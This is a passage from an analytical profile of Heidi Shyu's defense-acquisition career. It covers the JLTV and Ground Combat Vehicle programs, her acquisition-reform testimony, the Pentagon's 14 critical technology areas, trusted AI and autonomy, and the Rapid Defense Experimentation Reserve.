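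After Shyu left, the truck was found "not operationally suitable" because of problems with its reliability, maintenance, safety and crews' awareness of their surroundings (Feickert, 2020, *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)*). The Army approved full-rate production anyway in June 2019. It later planned to spend less on the truck in fiscal year 2021 and stretch purchases to 2042, to free money for other equipment. The Congressional Research Service also found signs in the Army's fiscal year 2023 budget documents that the next production contract would bring higher unit costs, so the savings from the affordable design that Shyu's team got into production may not last.

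### What she asked Congress to change

By 2015 Shyu was putting more blame on the acquisition process. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Reform of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015), she said that one manager of a major program had to make 31 trips to the Pentagon to brief officials before a single milestone decision. She also said that rules about corrosion applied even to software, that testers could add tests without considering the cost, and that hiring someone took eight or nine months, compared with about one in industry. When a program got into trouble, she said, other officials saw a chance to take its money, whereas a company would send its best people to help.

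In her written statement, *Reform of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015), Shyu said that a milestone review involved an average of more than 40 documents, which could take up to 18 months to review and approve. At the hearing she mentioned 79 documents, without explaining the difference.

She wanted Congress to give program managers more authority, including a reserve account for unexpected problems. In industry she could set money aside for this, but government budget officials treated such a reserve as money the program did not need yet. She supported seven Pentagon proposals to cut duplicate documents and turn some officials with oversight powers into advisers. She also wanted managers to be able to skip steps that did not apply to their programs, and she asked Congress to make a workforce development fund and faster hiring powers permanent.

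Shyu opposed giving the service chiefs, such as the Army's chief of staff, more power over program decisions. She wrote that they should concentrate on requirements and priorities because they rarely had the technical or industrial experience to judge whether a design was ready for production. That argument has some merit, though it also protected her own office's authority.

Senators at the hearing largely agreed that the process had too many layers. Senator Kelly Ayotte, who chaired the hearing, thought the layers let officials pass responsibility along. But Senator Joni Ernst pointed out that the GAO had for years rated the Pentagon's program management as high risk, and asked what Shyu was doing to improve it. Shyu described training courses, a series of increasingly senior jobs, and assignments at the Pentagon. Her answer was rather thin, since she did not say which of these were new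 or whether they had improved results.

The Navy's acquisition chief, Sean Stackley, agreed with her about the burdens on program managers, but he blamed the early failures of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, partly on too little oversight, because the Navy had cut its acquisition staff too far. The Navy had also reformed its process so that the people who wrote requirements and the people who bought ships worked together at every stage. The Army could presumably have done more of this without a new law. Nearly four years after she took charge of Army acquisition, Shyu admitted that the Army was not weighing requirements against cost and schedule very well. A month earlier her superior, Army Secretary John McHugh, had called the Army's record "too often a tale of failure", as Vergun reported in *McHugh* (2015).

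### How well her 2012 diagnosis held up

The first attempt at the Ground Combat Vehicle closely fits the part of Shyu's diagnosis about immature technology. But reviewers had reached that conclusion in 2010, so she was partly describing what the Army already knew. The second attempt fits her diagnosis less well, because its main weaknesses were a high price and a shrinking budget, and the late changes to its requirements were meant to make it cheaper. In 2012, less than two years before Hagel ended the program, Shyu cited the vehicle's acquisition strategy as an example of the Army's success.

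Changing requirements can help. The Army and Marine Corps cut the JLTV's expected price by almost half by changing its requirements before the companies began detailed engineering. The same changes would have cost far more after the companies had built their prototypes. Shyu gave a better account of this in 2015, when she told senators that the Army should weigh performance against cost, schedule and technical risk before it finalized requirements. She also added unrealistic schedules and unstable budgets to her list of causes.

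Two programs are too few to settle the matter, and these two differed in more than their management. The JLTV cost a small fraction as much per vehicle as the Ground Combat Vehicle, and the Marine Corps supported it. Lennox told senators in 2012 that soldiers could not safely take a Humvee off base, while improving the Bradley was still an option. The Army therefore had a fallback if it gave up the Ground Combat Vehicle but no good alternative to the JLTV, and better management might not have saved the Ground Combat Vehicle.

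## The Pentagon's chief technology officer, 2021–2025

President Biden nominated Shyu as Under Secretary in April 2021, after she had spent five years as a consultant and board member. Besides the boards already mentioned, *Heidi Shyu Nominated as Undersecretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (Martin, 2021) listed the drone software company Auterion Government Solutions, VK Integrated Systems and the investment firm Levitate Capital.

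Shyu emphasized small companies in her testimony on May 25, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Frank Kendall III* (2021), saying they develop much of the technology that gets stuck in the valley of death. Her model for helping them came from her years in industry. A large contractor's business unit had invited 23 small companies to hear about its hardest technical problems, then worked with one of them through two rounds of government research funding and into a program of record. Shyu wanted other large contractors to do the same, though her example was a single success that depended on a large company choosing to help. She also urged senators to renew the Small Business Innovation Research program, which was due to expire in 2022.

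Senator Elizabeth Warren held up the nomination over ethics. A congressional aide told Breaking Defense that Shyu agreed to stay out of decisions affecting her former clients for four years instead of two, and not to seek a waiver. Military.com's *Warren Extracts Agreement for Nominees to Refuse Defense Industry Work* (2021) reported instead that she agreed to stay out of the defense industry for at least four years after leaving the Pentagon. If that were right, her return to defense consulting in February 2025 would have broken the agreement.

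Shyu more likely made the narrower pledge. In a list of such pledges, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) credited her only with recusal from matters involving former clients, but noted that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had also promised not to seek a seat on a contractor's board. Some doubt remains because in March 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked Shyu's successor, Emil Michael, to match the commitments that she and other officials had made. The requests included taking no pay for four years from companies he had overseen.

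Warren lifted her hold in July 2021, and the Senate confirmed Shyu that month, according to *Senate Confirms Heidi Shyu as DOD’s Under Secretary for Research and Engineering* (Thropp, 2021).

### Fourteen critical technology areas

Shyu inherited a list of 11 technology priorities and meant to shorten it. In January 2022 she told reporters that she had "sort of failed" and had "ballooned it instead", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI, Networks, Hypersonics Are the Pentagon’s Top Research Priorities*. Her February 1 memo, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (Department of Defense, 2022), named 14 critical technology areas in three groups, which differ mainly in how much of the work private companies were already doing.

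| Group | Areas | The Pentagon's main role |
|---|---|---|
| Seed areas of emerging opportunity | Biotechnology; quantum science; future wireless networks; advanced materials | Support early research that could lead to large advances |
| Effective adoption areas | Trusted AI and autonomy; integrated networks; microelectronics; space technology; renewable energy; advanced computing and software; human-machine interfaces | Adopt commercial technology and adapt it to military use |
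| Defense-specific areas | Directed energy; hypersonics; integrated sensing and cyber | Lead the research itself |

The grouping followed a principle she had given the Senate, that the Pentagon should not duplicate private research and should spend its money on what companies will not develop. Phone makers already pay for better wireless chips, for example, but there is almost no civilian market for hypersonic missiles, which fly through the atmosphere at at least five times the speed of sound.

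Shyu had named hypersonic weapons a priority, but she did not want to match China or Russia missile for missile, which she called "a losing proposition". The Pentagon had asked for $2.865 billion to develop these weapons in fiscal year 2022, and its test ranges and wind tunnels were full. Shyu said the spending plan for fiscal year 2023 included a significant increase in test facilities. She also looked for cheaper materials and ways to automate production.

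Shyu's list of 14 priorities may have been too long to be useful. A priority list should help officials decide what to fund less, and hers left out very little. The defense industry already struggled to align its research with a changing list, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s Top Science Official Adds to Tech-Breakthrough Wishlist*, and a longer one could make that harder. Shyu added to the list because she considered every inherited area vital to deterring China and thought some important ones were missing. She may have been right, but her reasoning doesn't help an official with money for only half of the areas choose among them.

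GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an audit of the office Shyu had run, found this problem in practice. Each of the 14 areas had a roadmap with near-, mid- and far-term goals, but their contents varied widely. Eight covered laboratories and other infrastructure in detail, five covered the industrial base and only three covered the workforce. The office had issued no guidance on what a roadmap should contain, and it had not told the Army, Navy and Air Force how much to invest in each area.

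Shyu had the authority to issue that guidance but not to make the services fund it. Before she arrived, Congress had used the defense act for fiscal year 2020 to remove the office's authority over how research money was allocated. Her former office told GAO that it saw only top-line figures for the services' research budgets and generally had less than two weeks to review them. GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the office the power to certify those budgets, as Congress had already done for the Pentagon's chief information officer.

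Without that power, the Under Secretary has to persuade people. Shyu described one success on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, where she questioned a plan to spend billions of dollars closing a gap in an old space system. She thought the money would be better spent on a new system, and the council's chairman, General John Hyten, told the services to come back with a revised plan.

### Trusted AI and autonomy

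Shyu's memo defined AI as the engineering discipline of getting software to do tasks "that currently require human intelligence". It described machine learning as the part of AI in which software learns from examples, simulations or experience instead of following directly written rules. It defined autonomy as the discipline of expanding what robots can do while limiting the need for human interaction. AI and autonomy do not always occur together. A program that recommends a route to a truck driver uses AI but leaves the driving to a person, while a simple drone can fly a fixed course by itself with hardly any AI.

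In October 2021 she told Defense One that industry was already spending billions of dollars on both. She wanted the Pentagon to concentrate on trust, which meant understanding what the tools do and how to deploy them safely. She mainly wanted to use them in unmanned craft that were affordable, survivable and, in the published quotation, "attributable". She almost certainly said "attritable", a military term for equipment cheap enough to lose.

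Cheap craft are most useful in large numbers, but a force can't easily give each one its own pilot, and an enemy may jam the radio link. The craft then have to make some decisions alone, and their commander needs good reason to expect those decisions to be sensible. In her memo, Shyu therefore called for "evidence-based AI-assurance", which in practice means testing a system until there is a sound case that it will work as intended. The tests have to resemble the conditions of use, because a drone that recognizes trucks in the desert may miss them in snow. The memo set no standard for how much evidence is enough.

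Assurance of this kind deals with reliability, and a reliable weapon may still be one that nobody should use. Assurance can show that a drone usually identifies the right vehicle, but not whether a machine should be allowed to fire on the people inside, or who is responsible if it does. It also wouldn't settle whether people could keep control of AI far more capable than a drone's.

Under Shyu's division of labor, her office would mature AI technology and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would field it. The Pentagon later folded that center into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also sat outside her organization. The boundary between the two offices remained somewhat blurred. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, Michael wrote that they had overlapping interests in AI and should work closely to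 avoid conflicting efforts.

Shyu's office looked for AI prototypes to try in joint experiments. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD's Heidi Shyu Points to Joint Capabilities for AI Agility*, the office chose prototypes to fit specific scenarios for supplying forces under attack and for commanding land, sea and air forces together.

### The two-year budget gap

Soon after taking office in 2021, Shyu proposed the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a fund for testing promising prototypes. It was meant to remedy the two-year wait she had described to senators that year, but it was subject to the same wait, and its money arrived in 2023. "POM is a two-year process, I can't short-change that", she said of the services' spending plans in a talk quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon reveals 5 more funded RDER projects, including a top Marine priority* (2024). Her staff used the wait to plan experiments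 with military commanders so that work could start quickly.

Susanna Blume, the nominee to run the Pentagon's cost assessment office, agreed at the same 2021 hearing that the process was not agile enough, but defended it as comprehensive, inclusive and transparent. GAO noted that the process gives Congress the information it needs for oversight. A reserve is faster but gives Congress less of that information, because Congress approves a sum of money before officials have chosen every project.

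### The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve

The reserve was for needs that no single service had much reason to meet. The services buy most equipment, but combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in places such as the Pacific, find out what is missing in the field. A combatant command may badly need a radio that lets Navy ships communicate with Air Force jets, but the services may spend their budgets on new ships and jets instead.

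Proposals could come from anywhere in the department, though the services submitted most of them. The first round started with more than 200. Shyu's office selected 32 for a closer look and funded field tests for 23. The services managed the tests, which took 12 to 24 months. Twice a year the Pentagon held a testing campaign called Technology Readiness Experimentation, where developers could show their equipment and officials could look for future projects. After the trials, senior leaders decided which projects to hand over to the services. A second round, with 25 funded projects, was under way by August 2024.

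High-altitude balloons are probably the best example of what the reserve could do. They carry surveillance or communications equipment above the reach of most anti-aircraft weapons. Shyu said none of the services had wanted to develop the balloons, but the Army and Air Force asked for them after her office tested them. Another project was a 16-foot unmanned speedboat for the Navy. One official said the reserve had helped the boat win production money from another program, bringing the first boats forward by at least two years.

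A third project, the Maritime Targeting Cell, combines data from satellites and other sensors for Marines. In March 2023 it topped the list of items the Navy and Marine Corps wanted but had not fit into their budgets, at $45.3 million. Breaking Defense wrote that the reserve "came to the rescue". The reserve must have covered only part of that amount, at least at first, because Pentagon figures in GAO's audit put its entire funding for fiscal year 2023 at $24.8 million, an average of a little over $1 million for each of its 23 projects.

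### How many projects reached the services

Officials gave very different counts for the first round's 23 funded projects. Shyu's office told Breaking Defense in August 2024 that nine had moved to the services and five of those had money in the services' 2025 budget requests. That October, Thomas Browning, whose office oversaw the reserve, said four had become programs of record and about a dozen more could still move forward, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Eyes Tech Investments for New Round of RDER*. The Pentagon's figure in GAO's 2026 audit was 19 of 23, or 83%.

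Some of the difference comes from timing, because another 11 projects were awaiting decisions in August 2024. If nearly all of them later succeeded, the total would be close to 19. Definitions probably explain some of it too. GAO's audit defines a transition as the transfer of a prototype to a program of record, but it counts a project as a failure only if it missed its technical goals or did not inform a service's program. A project that met its goals and informed a program without joining it counts as neither. None of the counts measures how many systems soldiers and sailors were using.

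In a report on the fiscal year 2025 budget, Senate appropriators wrote that the reserve had "not resulted in accelerated fielding outcomes" and that less than a third of its 2023 projects had graduated, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Panel Questions Effectiveness Of DoD Rapid Experimentation Effort*. The criticism was a little harsh, since money had arrived only in 2023 and projects could take two years. But the Pentagon's claims of time saved were estimates by officials who had an interest in keeping the program.

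Lawmakers also thought the reserve duplicated other programs, and they had a good case. The Pentagon's research office already ran a very similar program, the Rapid Prototyping Program, which built prototypes in 12 to 24 months to meet urgent needs that no single service was addressing. The older program received $109.2 million in fiscal year 2023, more than four times as much as the reserve, and had the same reported success rate of 83%. Shyu campaigned to save the reserve anyway, telling Breaking Defense, "We're doing things because the services are not."

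The services also complained to GAO. Navy officials were frustrated that the research office chose projects that did not always match Navy priorities. This is a weak objection to a fund meant for needs that the services neglect, but it helps explain why a service might be slow to adopt the results.

The Army's complaint was more damaging. Its officials said they had first understood the reserve to be "free money". In fiscal year 2024 they learned that the Pentagon would offset it with cuts elsewhere in the Army's research budget. A service that won a project would have to give up something it had already planned, so it had much less reason to propose one.

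The reserve also did not close the gap that Shyu had described to the Senate. It paid for experiments, but a successful prototype still had to wait for a place in a service's budget. To shorten that wait, her office managed another fund, the program to Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which Congress created in fiscal year 2022. It pays small or nontraditional contractors to start production before regular budget funding is available. The unmanned speedboat received its production money from this program.

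So did Vanilla, a long-endurance drone that graduated from the reserve in 2024. Its maker, Platform Aerospace, expected to increase production from one a month to four in 2026, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025). A manager there said the reserve's staff had helped the company understand the confusing path to a program of record. Together, the two funds could carry a small firm much of the way across the valley of death, but the service still had to provide a lasting budget.

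### Her successor and her return to business

In June 2025, five months after Shyu left, the Pentagon released a fiscal year 2026 budget that proposed ending the reserve. The stated aim was to "streamline defense innovation redundancy" (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25*). Existing projects would be funded until they finished, but no new ones would start.

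Alexander Lovett, the official in charge of prototyping, described the change more favorably, telling reporters in July 2025 that the reserve's methods had been "institutionalized" and that the Pentagon no longer needed a separate program. He was partly right, since the twice-yearly testing campaign continued, with a focus on drones and defenses against them. But an official in the research office told GAO that the reserve was no longer a priority for senior leaders. Without its own money, joint experimentation again depends more on the services, whose reluctance to pay for joint needs was the reason for creating the reserve.

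Michael, a former chief business officer of Uber, also reversed Shyu's decision to lengthen the priority list. In November 2025 he cut it from 14 areas to six, including applied AI, directed energy and hypersonics. The Pentagon had placed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under him that August, making one official responsible for both maturing AI and fielding it. The shorter list makes the department's priorities clearer, but in February 2026 GAO still asked Congress to consider giving his office more say over the services' budgets.

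Shyu started her new consulting company in February 2025, the month after she left office. She is also an independent director of the quantum-computing company Xanadu and sits on its committee for nominations, governance and pay, according to Xanadu's biography. Quantum science was one of the four seed areas in her 2022 memo.
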